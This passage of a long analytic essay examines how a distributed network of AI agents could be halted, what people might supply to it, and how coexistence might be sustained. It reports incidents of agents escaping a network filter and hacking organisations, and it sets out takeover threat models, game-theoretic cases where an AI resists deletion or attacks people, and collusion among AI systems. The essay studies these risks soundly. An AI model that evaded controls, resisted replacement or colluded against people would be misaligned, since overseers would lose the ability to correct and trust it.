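Companies have a commercial reason not to wipe an agent's memory, since the memory makes customers less likely to leave. In *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, von Thun argues that chatbots are fairly easy to swap, but that an agent is much harder to replace when it knows a customer's preferences and works through her bank account, calendar and email. He directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies.

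Suppose it would take ten hours to connect a new agent to everything and teach it what the old one knew. Someone who values her time at $20 an hour would switch only if the new agent was worth at least $200 more to her. Her present supplier could raise its price or favour shops that pay it a commission without losing her, as long as this left her less than $200 worse off.

Von Thun adds that large companies are bundling agents with products people already use, such as Google's Gemini with Android and Meta's Muse with WhatsApp, while restricting rivals' access. He accepts that the market is still competitive and that many of these harms are only beginning to appear. Among other remedies, he proposes rules that would let people switch services easily, and a duty on agents to serve their users rather than their owners.

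Easier switching would cut the ten hours to minutes and give people real power over any one supplier. It would help them much less to manage without an agent. If shops and clinics came to deal only with agents, people could switch agents every week but would still need one.

### Few data centres, many copies

Someone who wanted to stop today's most powerful AI systems would need to deal with fairly few companies and data centres. A few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, and the largest data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city. Many agents also rely on a model that a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic runs and that they reach over the internet, so they would stop working if the company cut off access.

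A network that looks distributed to its users may have only a few points where it can fail or where somebody can stop it. In an apparent example from September 2026, users reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini had all failed in the same minute. Cursor, a tool for writing code, went down almost at once because it depends on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to Insider.gr's *Έπεσαν ChatGTP, Grok, Claude και Gemini*. Insider.gr suspected a problem with shared cloud or network equipment but didn't confirm the cause.

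Copies make a network harder to stop, because a company can't recall a model once it has published the weights. Smaller models run on a single ordinary computer, and existing chips would keep working for years after the supply of new ones was cut off. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet through a lasting *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that security experts doubt this, because the internet is fragmented and an AI botnet would need a great deal of computing power. The largest models need racks of expensive chips, so their escaped copies could run in far fewer places than an ordinary computer virus can.

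Concentration therefore makes a halt easier to carry out, but it also lets a few companies decide whether to halt, and a halt affects everyone at once. Spreading AI across many owners would weaken the control that von Thun worries about, but then nobody could switch it all off.

Switching an agent off may not undo what it has done. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that emergency switches and rollbacks, which return a system to an earlier state, might not work on agents whose actions are irreversible. For example, a company can't unsend 10,000 emails, and stopping an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records might leave them in a worse state than letting it finish.

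### Last resorts

If ordinary controls failed, governments might consider much cruder measures. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) made a preliminary assessment of three: knocking out electronics over very large areas, shutting down the internet worldwide, and sending specialised AI tools against the rogue system. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), none was reliable and all carried severe risks of damage to everyone else.

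Under the stopping rule, only a very large and fairly certain danger could justify such serious harm, and it would be hard to be certain. RAND also ran an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that a key need was to work out who or what was behind the attack. Officials would respond quite differently if they suspected a foreign government rather than a runaway program.

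Even a company can misdiagnose a fault in its own network. In November 2025, a faulty file at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large number of websites, took down X, ChatGPT and many other services. Lokmat Times' *Global outage was caused by internal error, not cyberattack* (2025) reports that the company at first mistook the fault for a huge attack. Engineers then stopped the file from spreading and restored an older version. Although both the mistake and the fix were ordinary, the disruption lasted for hours.

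### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic showed in 2026 that they could halt at least some of their own work. About a month after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, it announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. *Path to Astra* explains that the company delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, wrote on 31 August that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

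OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. Days later, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

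The companies probably lost a good deal of money and time to these halts. But the halts mainly affected training, testing and products that nobody outside the companies had begun to use, when stopping is easiest. Withdrawing ChatGPT, which has more than 800 million weekly users, would be much harder. The companies also paused after things had gone wrong, so the halts are better evidence that developers can stop than that they will stop in time.

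But competition discourages companies from pausing. Suppose a pause would cost a company $30 million and prevent an expected $100 million of harm, of which only $10 million would fall on the company. The pause would benefit society overall but leave the company $20 million worse off. If rivals carried on and caused some of the harm anyway, the public would gain less.

Anthropic had acknowledged this pressure in February. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Google announced its Gemini 4 Argon model on 30 September, within days of OpenAI's widest pause. Amodei's essay called for the industry to coordinate its pace. Sam Altman agreed, but Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. The pauses went ahead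 anyway, so competition doesn't make stopping impossible, but it probably makes pauses shorter and rarer than they would be if every company had to stop at once.

### The outages of November 2026

A network can be hard to do without even if nothing in it resists being stopped. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email and office services failed around the world. Microsoft preliminarily attributed the failure to a software defect that had gone unnoticed since July, according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026). A routine change sent more work to the servers that direct traffic when about 14% of their capacity was already out of action. As servers stopped responding, the system automatically passed their traffic to the others, which then failed too. At the worst point, more than 80% were unresponsive, and full recovery took over 24 hours.

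The next day, faulty data flooded the network that American air traffic controllers use, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the country. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day. Investigators linked the flood to a new router in Arkansas, though by 18 November the FAA hadn't published why the router failed. The bank JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines also had faults on 16 November. By the 18th, people had reported problems at 13 services and nine organisations had confirmed a fault, according to IBTimes UK's *'15 Days Until America Goes Dark'*.

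Microsoft said that AI agents had played no part in the outages, and the head of the FAA said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", though rumours spread that hackers or a superintelligence had caused them, and some people bought generators. AI may have contributed indirectly. According to *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Guardian, experts pointed to decades-old equipment and to how quickly companies now patch their software, because AI models find flaws faster than anyone can safely fix them. Companies can't simply slow down, since attackers can use similar models to find the same flaws.

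An accidental outage gives a rough idea of how much disruption deliberately shutting down a network would cause. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said in Kiến Thức's *Ba sự cố liên tiếp làm rung chuyển hạ tầng số Mỹ* (2026) that many firms treat Microsoft 365 as ordinary software and haven't fully assessed the risk of depending on a single platform. A deliberate shutdown could be less disruptive than an outage if people had time to prepare, or far more disruptive if it lasted for months.

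The FAA did manage to ground flights nationwide, only 18 minutes after noticing that radar and radio contact had become unreliable. The decision was costly but fairly simple, because a plane that hasn't taken off can wait safely at the gate. Patients in intensive care can't safely wait, so a hospital that depended on agents would need staff who could take over within minutes.

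## What use would the network have for people?

A hospital that ran on AI agents would still need nurses who could take over, so people can be useful to a network that outperforms them. Writers who expect the network to keep humanity as a resource often don't say what the resource would be. People could supply energy, matter, data, attention, bodily labour or legal standing. Some of these could stay valuable for decades, while others would be useless to the network or wouldn't protect the people who supplied them.

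The best-known name for the general idea is *standing reserve*, meaning a stock kept ready for use. The German philosopher Martin Heidegger argued in *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954) that modern technology makes everything look like this. A power station turns the Rhine into a supplier of water pressure. A forester may walk the same paths as his grandfather, but the timber industry now directs his work. Heidegger pointed to the phrase "human resources" as a sign that people might come to see themselves as stock too. He thought they could never be merely that, because they also organise other things as stock, but this exception would weaken if machines took over the organising.

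Heidegger's idea of stock is too broad to show how badly off anyone would be, since it covers both a reserve goalkeeper and a prisoner in a labour camp. In a 1949 lecture that he later developed into the essay, he called mechanised farming "in essence the same" as the production of corpses in gas chambers. Critics have long objected that this ignores the most important difference between them. It is more useful to ask what exactly people would supply to the network, and what would happen to them when something else could supply it.

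### Why people make bad batteries

In the 1999 film *The Matrix*, machines grow people in pods and use their body heat for power. Wheeler (2017), in *Why are Humans used as Batteries (a power source) in the Matrix?*, quotes the film's claim that each body produces more than 25,000 BTUs of heat. If that is a daily figure, each person would have to eat about 6,300 kilocalories a day to produce that much heat.

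Someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day takes in

2,000 × 4,184 joules ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 97 watts

which is about as much as an old-fashioned light bulb uses. A body can't give out more energy than it takes in, as Syfy explains, and a person lying in a pod gives out nearly all of it as heat.

This heat is also hard to use. An engine can turn heat into work only if the source is hotter than its surroundings, and the largest share it can convert is 1 − (surroundings ÷ source), with both temperatures in kelvin. For a body at 310 K (37°C) in a room at 293 K (20°C), that limit is about 5.5%, or 5 watts. A power station that burned the same food at 35% efficiency would produce about 34 watts, almost seven times as much. Running Colossus 2, the 946-megawatt data centre, on body heat would take nearly 190 million people.

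The film also mentions "a form of fusion", which would make the people unnecessary. Wheeler suggests that the machines' own laws forbade genocide, and that using people as batteries was a compromise that avoided a civil war among the machines. Under this theory about a fictional world, the people survive because a law protects them, and their usefulness is an excuse.

The network could not easily use human brains as computers, because nobody knows how to run somebody else's calculations on a brain, and people can report their conclusions at only about 10 bits a second. Otherwise, brains might be more worth harvesting than body heat, since a brain runs on about 20 watts and, on the estimates Restrepo cites, does far more computing per watt than any chip.

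### The argument from matter

In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that an AI need not love or hate you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else." People sometimes confuse this idea with the premise of *The Matrix*, in which the machines need living people. Yudkowsky's AI has no use for living people and would destroy them as a side effect of using their atoms.

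Yudkowsky assumes that the AI has *molecular nanotechnology*, machinery that can rearrange matter atom by atom, and could rebuild the solar system unopposed. It would then arrange matter in whatever way served its goal, and people would survive only if that goal specifically included them. In a later exchange, which the economist Bryan Caplan published with his replies, Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. If it left a person alive, it would give up the paperclips it could have made instead. Caplan (2016) agreed that AI systems are not "automatically nice".

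Human bodies would give the network very little material. *The global biomass of wild mammals* puts the combined mass of all people at about 390 million tonnes, or roughly one part in 15 trillion of the Earth's mass. Most of that is oxygen, carbon and hydrogen, which are easy to find elsewhere. The land people use would be worth much more, since farming alone covers about a third of the world's land. A network that needed land for solar panels would have a reason to clear farms even if it had no interest in the farmers.

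Being a source of matter gives people no bargaining power, because the network gets the matter by removing them. This use also becomes more dangerous to people as machines improve, whereas most other uses for people become less important. Today's machines can't make anything from a farmer's body, and they need other people to install solar panels.

The argument depends on the network being indifferent as well as powerful. A network with no overall goal might not try to rebuild anything, though many separate owners could still take the land piece by piece. Even slight concern for people might lead the network to spare them if it had to give up little to do so.

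### How much human text is left?

Companies trained the first large language models mainly on text that people had written for other purposes, such as novels, repair manuals and arguments about football. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) projected that sometime between 2026 and 2032, training sets would grow as large as the stock of public human text. It estimated that stock at roughly 300 trillion tokens, though it could be about three times larger or smaller.

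That covers only what people have written and made public. If eight billion people each spoke 10,000 words a day, they would produce about 300 trillion tokens of speech in three days. Almost nobody records this speech, so a company that ran short of text would have a reason to want microphones in more homes.

The alternative is *synthetic data*, which models produce themselves. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model only on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth round, a prompt about medieval church building produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Researchers call this degradation *model collapse*.

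When models train on text written by earlier models, rare things disappear first. Suppose one sentence in 10,000 mentions a particular village festival, and each model trains on 10,000 sentences written by the previous one. Even if every model copied the frequencies it saw perfectly, there would be about a 37% chance that the first round didn't mention the festival at all. After that, no later model could learn of it from the previous model's text. The chance that the festival had vanished would rise to about 84% after ten rounds. A single new article by somebody who had been there would bring it back.

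*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that models inevitably collapse when they train only on synthetic data, and that enough real data keeps them stable. The amount needed is less clear. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that errors kept building up in diffusion models, which are often used to generate images, when only 10% of the data in each round was real.

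Some researchers avoid collapse by keeping all the old data and adding the new to it, but *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites others who argue that this only delays the problem. Part of the disagreement may be over what "collapse" means. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) applies the word to any model that makes significantly larger errors than it would have made with the same amount of natural data, so a model that has collapsed in this sense might still be useful.

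Companies also train models differently from Shumailov and colleagues. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) contrasts experiments that ran for five to ten rounds on purely synthetic data with more realistic training, which has one to three rounds and uses data that is up to half synthetic. Microsoft trained its 2024 model Phi-4 largely on synthetic text, much of it produced by GPT-4o, and Phi-4 beat GPT-4o on some science questions. Synthetic data works especially well when a computer can check it, for example by running a generated program.

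As of 2026, the shortage of human text seems more likely to raise the cost of developing AI than to stop it. AI developers still benefit from new human data, particularly on questions only people can settle, such as whether a joke is funny or a shoe pinches. But they might not need many people for this. A poll of 1,000 people can estimate the share of a country that holds an opinion to within about three percentage points.

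Supplying data also protects people less than supplying milk protects a cow, because the network can keep using a copy of a novel after the novelist dies. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies. The company already had what it needed from the authors, who got the money because copyright law gave them a claim to it.

### Zuboff and the price of attention

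People also leave data behind whenever they use a phone or a website. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff argues that companies such as Google collect far more of this data than they need to improve their services. She calls the excess *behavioural surplus*. The companies use it to predict what people will do, sell advertisers access to those predictions, and try to steer people so that the predictions come true.

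Zuboff rejects the saying that people who use a free service are the product. She says the product is what companies extract from those people, in whom the companies have no further interest. She compares them to elephants that poachers kill for ivory.

The comparison exaggerates, since people get maps and email from Google, while an elephant gets nothing from a poacher. Evgeny Morozov objected that Zuboff blames surveillance for much that companies would do anyway for profit. Cory Doctorow argued that she takes the companies' boasts about their ability to persuade too seriously, and that their real power comes from monopoly. An experiment at eBay partly supports this doubt. The company stopped buying certain search adverts in randomly chosen parts of the United States and found little effect on its sales. Companies may therefore be worse at steering people than Zuboff fears, but they still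 have a reason to watch them.

Advertisers pay for attention because the people watching might buy something. Meta took in about $164 billion in 2024 and had about 3.35 billion daily users, or roughly $49 per user. Revenue per user would fall if people lost their wages, even if they spent all day on Instagram. It could also fall if personal agents did the shopping, because sellers would then target the agents instead. Human attention might lose much of its value to advertisers before machines could do manual jobs such as plumbing.

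A network could also use people to catch its mistakes. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends treating human participation as a scarce resource that safety depends on. It proposes experiments on whether people notice errors that researchers plant, and on how their supervision changes when they are tired or watching several agents. People would remain useful in this way as long as they caught errors that other machines missed, which is another reason for them to keep their skills.

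### AI agents that hire people

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), wrote in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that chaining a man to an oar as a source of power degrades him. He thought it almost as degrading to give him a repetitive factory job that needs only a minute part of his brain. The same objection applies if a network employs a person only for her hands, however well it pays her.

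RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for physical tasks. Its suggested tasks include inspecting a shopfront, collecting a package and documenting an event. An agent can search for workers and book them automatically through a program. In July the platform claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), and its home page lists more than 787,000 profiles.

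There is much less evidence of work. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 listings public on 20 February. Clients posted 99 of them through programs, which doesn't prove that an AI acted alone, since a person can use a program too. The median pay was $25 per worker. Only 37 listings were marked as completed, and 35 of those showed no filled places. A reporter who tried the site for Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing.

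By the end of May the site had more listings, but agents still seemed to account for few of them. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, found 981 listings, of which 779 were real tasks. Labels on the site identified the client as an agent or bot for 72 of these tasks, which came from only 20 named accounts. Nearly half of the real tasks required physical action. More than half of all the listings had already been cancelled, and two rival sites were almost empty.

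The labels aren't reliable either. In February almost all listings were labelled as having a human client, including all those posted through programs. Workers therefore often can't tell who or what they are working for. Some tasks involved fraud or impersonation, and a worker who sees only one harmless-looking step may not realise what it is for.

One clearer case of an AI agent hiring people is Luna, which the company Andon Labs put in charge of a shop in San Francisco. Luna posted job advertisements, interviewed applicants by phone and chose whom to hire, as Blooloop reports. It hired two full-time workers, according to Fortune (2026). Andon Labs guaranteed the workers' pay, so the experiment shows that an agent can recruit people but not that a business run this way would make money.

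Robots are the obvious replacement for people, but for now people have a large advantage because they can handle unfamiliar objects and there is usually somebody nearby. A person near a shopfront, for example, can photograph it more easily than a robot sent from across the city. But some people are already helping to train the robots that may replace them. Komando (2026), in *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores*, reports that robots can't learn hand movements from the internet, so companies buy footage of people at work. A staffing app better known for supplying cooks offers some of these jobs. Once a robot has learned to wash dishes, its maker can copy the skill to every other robot of the same design.

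### Somebody to sign the lease

Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, but Andon Labs signed the three-year lease and formally employs the two shop workers, because the law required a person or a company to be responsible. AI systems have no legal standing of their own, so they depend on people to own things, make binding promises and take the blame.

A better robot can't replace people in this legal role without a change in the law or a way round it. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires company directors to be human, as Arbel and colleagues note, and the AI-run companies they propose would still need human owners. But the law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that existing American law might already let a program control a company with no human members, though other lawyers dispute this.

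Even a strict rule might require very few people and give them very little control. In the 1990s the roughly 575 residents of Sark, a small island in the English Channel, held an estimated 15,000 company directorships. A few held well over a thousand each, more than anyone can supervise. If each human owner served a thousand AI companies, eight million people could be enough for eight billion companies, and most of humanity would get nothing from the rule.

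JURIST cites the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen, who some forty years ago imagined a company that gradually lost all its people without anyone noticing. Its products and paperwork would look the same as before, and a human signature would make the change even harder to spot.

The need for signatures nevertheless gives people a legal means of control that the need for their labour doesn't. Legislators can decide how many companies one person may own, how much she must know about them and whether she can be sued for what they do. These rules could keep people in charge as long as people controlled the legislature.

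### What livestock get for being useful

Farm animals are a good test of whether usefulness protects anyone. Being useful to people has made them far more numerous but given them no control over the farm. Livestock weigh about 630 million tonnes, which is 30 times as much as all wild land mammals and 15 times as much as all wild marine mammals, according to the Weizmann Institute. In the 1850s, wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals combined. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that people and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while the wild total has fallen by more than half.

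Usefulness doesn't even protect individual animals from being killed. Hatcheries that breed hens for eggs kill billions of male chicks every year, usually on the day they hatch, because the males don't lay eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat. Usefulness also lasts only until something cheaper can do the same job, as happened when tractors replaced farm horses. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that companies are trying to make beef without cows. If they succeed, there will be far fewer cattle.

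Even if the network found people useful, it would not necessarily treat them well, because good treatment benefits an owner only as long as it increases total output. If 100 hens in a shed each lay 300 eggs a year, the total is 30,000. If the farmer crowds in 150 hens, each might lay only 250, but the total rises to 37,500. As long as the extra eggs are worth more than the extra feed, the farmer earns more by treating every hen worse.

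Hens have done better where people cared about them for reasons other than their eggs. The European Union banned the barest cages from 2012 because enough people objected to them. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about AI on their website. A system that wanted people only for some product, such as art or true statements, would keep whichever people produced the most of it, in conditions that used the fewest resources, and might breed more productive ones. It would treat people well for their own sake only if it cared about them at least a little.

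This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an AI would look after people because it liked art. The website goes further in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, arguing that a superintelligence would find something better than people for almost any purpose, and that far more of its possible goals would lead it to discard people than to preserve them. But we can learn little about which goals are likely by counting them, because developers don't pick an AI system's goals at random. They try hard to make it care about people, though they may fail.

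Unlike hens, people can also organise, leave or refuse to work. But this helps only if they are free to do it and hard to replace. Sugar planters in eighteenth-century Jamaica depended entirely on enslaved Africans, yet worked them so hard that deaths outnumbered births, because the planters could buy more people. English labourers were in a much better position after the Black Death killed at least a third of the population in 1348 and 1349. Parliament tried to hold down their wages by law, but employers were so short of workers that they often paid more anyway, since a labourer they turned down could walk to the next village.

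Being needed could therefore keep some people alive, but they would have a lasting say only if the network lost something when they refused. A worker on RentAHuman can turn down any task, but in February the site had about 539,000 registered workers for 12,049 places, or nearly 45 people for each place.

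## Under what conditions could people and the network live side by side?

A network that could easily replace people would need some other reason to leave them alone. Writers who expect coexistence mostly rely on law and trade, rivalry among AI systems, goodwill that developers build in, or people deliberately keeping the network dependent on them.

### A country to retire in

The economist Robin Hanson cares less about whether machines share people's values than about whether they obey the law. Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* quotes him comparing this to choosing a country to retire in. A retired couple who move to Portugal have few skills to sell there, and they don't need the neighbours to share their religion or taste in music. They mainly need a country where nobody will take their house. Hanson thinks people will be in a similar position once robots are far more capable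 than they are. If the robots keep the peace with people under the same law they use among themselves, people could live comfortably on their savings for a long time, though they would not have a central role in society.

His argument depends on people and robots living under the same law. A robot that helped to seize people's land would weaken the rule that protects its own, so even a robot that had no use for people and didn't care about them would have a reason to object.

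But a society can protect property among its own members and still take it from outsiders. American courts enforced contracts between settlers during the same decades in which the government broke treaties with Native nations. In 1823 the Supreme Court ruled that those nations could sell their land only to the government, so the government had no rival bidders. In 1832 the Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but in 1838 soldiers began forcing the Cherokee out, and the settlers did not conclude that their own farms were at risk.

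Hanson's protection fails if machines can take from people without any machine fearing that it will be next. Machines could easily single out people. This would be a little harder if people and machines owned shares in the same companies, because seizing a company would hurt both, but machines could still cancel people's shares and keep their own.

### Contracts with machines

Hanson describes a time when people have little to sell. Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) focuses more on an earlier period, when AI systems are roughly as capable as people and either side could badly hurt the other.

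Under today's law an AI system is property. If its goals overlap with its owner's by 40%, the owner would do better to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The AI can't pursue its goals once it has gone, so it has a reason to resist, and the owner and the government have a reason to strike before it does. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks the other or ignores it, with these payoffs:

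| | AI attacks | AI ignores people |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People ignore AI** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI attacks, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring it. If the AI ignores them, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring it. People therefore do better by attacking in either case, and so does the AI. Each gets 1,000, though each would get 3,000 if both ignored the other. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side's best move leads to a worse result for both than if neither had made it.

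Some obvious remedies don't work in this model. Threatening to punish the AI would do little to deter it if it already expects its owner to delete it. People could promise never to switch it off, but they would lose about as much by keeping the promise as the AI would gain, so the AI would have good reason to doubt them. No court could enforce a contract between the two sides not to attack each other, because a successful attack would leave nobody able to sue.

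Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make ordinary contracts, own property and sue, as companies already can. An AI good at modelling proteins might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. A court can enforce a contract of that size. In their model, each such deal is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 deals each has earned more than 5,000, the most either could have gained by attacking.

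### How much the future has to matter

That sum gives the last deal as much weight as the first. But most people would rather have $100 now than next year, and an AI that expected to be gone next year would care even less about what it could earn then.

A smaller version of the game shows how much this matters. Suppose people and an AI deal with each other once a year, and each gets 3 in every year that both cooperate. If one betrays the other, it gets 5 that year, but from then on they fight and get 1 a year each. Let *w* be the weight that the AI gives next year compared with this one, so that if *w* is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next year is worth 9 now. Cooperating for ever is worth

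3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − *w*)

and betraying people this year is worth

5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w* ÷ (1 − *w*)

Multiplying both by (1 − *w*) shows that cooperation is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, or *w* ≥ 0.5. This is easy to satisfy, because the AI only has to care half as much about next year as about this one.

If people had little left to offer, cooperation might yield only 1.2 a year. The condition would then be 1.2 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, so *w* would have to be at least 0.95. Even a perfectly patient AI would betray people if it saw a 6% chance each year that the relationship would end anyway. If cooperation yielded less than 1, the AI would betray people however patient it was.

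If the AI grew stronger, the effect could be the same as if it lost interest in trade. If it became so powerful that fighting still left it with 2.9 a year, *w* would again have to be at least 0.95, even with cooperation worth 3.

In Salib and Goldstein's game, a successful attack brings a much larger prize of 5,000 all at once, while trade brings 3 a round. Trade is worth more only if the AI gives each round at least 0.9994 times the weight of the one before. With one deal a day, this means giving next year at least about 80% of the weight of this year. A patient AI would do that, and with a thousand such deals a day almost any AI would prefer trade. But an AI that expected its developer to replace it within months might prefer to attack even with daily deals, so contracts can keep the peace only with systems that expect to last long enough to benefit from them.

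### When people have little left to sell

Salib and Goldstein accept that some AI systems might become so powerful that they needed nothing from people and risked nothing by attacking them. They expect this to take longer than many people think, because people would keep a comparative advantage in some work. But comparative advantage only makes trading better than not trading, and an AI system deciding whether to attack would compare trading with taking. Suppose a data-centre company gains $2 million a year from trading with the farmers in a valley, but could gain $50 million a year by removing them and using the land for solar panels. The farmers are safe only if removing them would cost the company more than the extra $48 million a year.

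Cooperation could break down well before people ran out of things to sell. If everyone could see that an AI would have no reason to cooperate after 2050, people would have a reason to attack in 2049, which would give the AI a reason to attack in 2048, and so on back to the present. In laboratory games with a known last round, people usually cooperate until close to the end, but AI systems might reason backwards more thoroughly. Uncertainty about the date would help, because neither side would know when to attack first.

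In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill proposes training very capable AI systems to avoid risk, paying them for their work, and building institutions that let people make credible contracts with them. A risk-averse AI might value ten data centres at 90 points and a thousand at 100. An attempted takeover with an even chance of winning the thousand or getting nothing would be worth 50 points to it, so it would rather have ten as wages. An AI that valued every data centre equally would take the gamble.

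This arrangement might require little of people, since ten data centres are only 1% of what they would be protecting. It would stop working if the takeover's chance of success rose above 90%, and developers might fail to make the AI cautious in the right way. A cautious AI that didn't trust people to keep providing the data centres might also decide that attacking was safer.

An arrangement in which people and machines both gain from trade under law fails once either side expects to gain more by seizing everything than from all its future trade. People could delay this by paying machines reliably and by keeping the ability to inflict heavy losses on an attacker.

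### Who would people be trading with?

People can enforce a contract only if they can identify whom to sue, which may be impossible with a distributed network. Arbel and colleagues imagine a man in 2030 who lets his AI assistant speed up his internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults agents from several other companies. Three months later the FBI calls, because his home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. The agents that scanned the neighbourhood no longer exist, the others insist that they followed instructions, and nobody can trace the one that authorised the change. It isn't clear how many separate AI systems took part.

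The AI-run companies that Arbel and colleagues propose would make this easier by tying each action to a company with property to lose. The AI managing a company would need the company's money and computing power to pursue its goals, so it would have a reason to vet the agents it used and to share control only with those that had matching goals. Companies that chose badly would lose their resources and close. If this worked, AI systems would do much of the policing of other AI systems out of self-interest.

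The threat of losing property does little to deter a company that owns very little. A company with $10,000 in the bank can't lose much more than that, even if it causes $5 million of damage. Legislators could require such companies to carry insurance, as they do with drivers. The AI in Salib and Goldstein's model owns what it earns, so it has more to gain from honest trade than an AI managing a company whose human owner can withdraw the profits at any time.

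### Checks among machines

Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems check one another more formally, with people holding some of the roles. A labour department's AI might examine whether a company's hiring software discriminates, and a court's AI might judge whether the government's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. Companies' systems would check the government's in turn. They compare this to the separation of powers in the United States, whose founders wanted no single power to regulate itself.

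They think this is necessary because the main way of making AI behave well today, having people rate a model's answers, resembles a parent correcting a child and can't scale to billions of agents. A court works because "judge" and "jury" are well-defined jobs, so it depends less on the character of whoever fills them. They also doubt that regulators who rely on business graduates with spreadsheets could catch trading programs that had learned to collude.

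Having several auditors helps much less if they share blind spots. Suppose two AI auditors each miss one fraud in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. If they are copies of the same model and miss the same frauds, the second catches nothing the first missed. Only a few companies make the most capable models, so several government departments could easily end up using the same model as their auditor.

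*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, examines the markets in which such agents would trade. The researchers expect these markets to grow up unplanned and closely tied to the human economy, so that a crash among agents could spread to people. They consider building the markets on purpose, with controlled links to the rest of the economy, and discuss giving people's agents equal budgets in some auctions so that rich users' agents don't always win.

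*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al., 2025) argues that human-level ability might first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it alone, so testing each agent separately would miss it. The paper calls for records that auditors can inspect, reputations that follow agents from one deal to the next, and safeguards against collusion.

### Would rivals protect people or combine against them?

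Collusion is a danger even among simple programs. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues let pricing programs compete in a simulated market. The programs learned to keep prices high by punishing any rival that lowered its price, although they exchanged no messages and had not been told to cooperate. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations and found that, in markets with only two stations, profit margins rose only when both had adopted pricing software.

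In a repeated game, the prospect of future dealings might keep an AI honest with people, but it could also help AI systems cooperate with one another at people's expense.

Powerful rivals have sometimes divided a weaker neighbour and sometimes left it independent. Russia, Prussia and Austria distrusted one another, but between 1772 and 1795 they divided all of Poland among themselves, partly so that none would gain too much. Siam, now Thailand, lost territory to Britain and France but kept its independence because both powers preferred a buffer between their colonies to a shared border. A buffer is useful to rivals only while their fear of each other is stronger than their desire for its territory.

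People would be safest if rival AI systems needed their support. Suppose winning a dispute takes more than half of the world's computing power, and two groups of AI systems control 45% each while people control 10%. Neither group can win alone, so people can offer their share to whichever group treats them better, which gives them as much bargaining power as either group. If one group grows to 51%, it no longer needs people's share. Even at 45% each, the two groups could make a deal with each other and leave people out.

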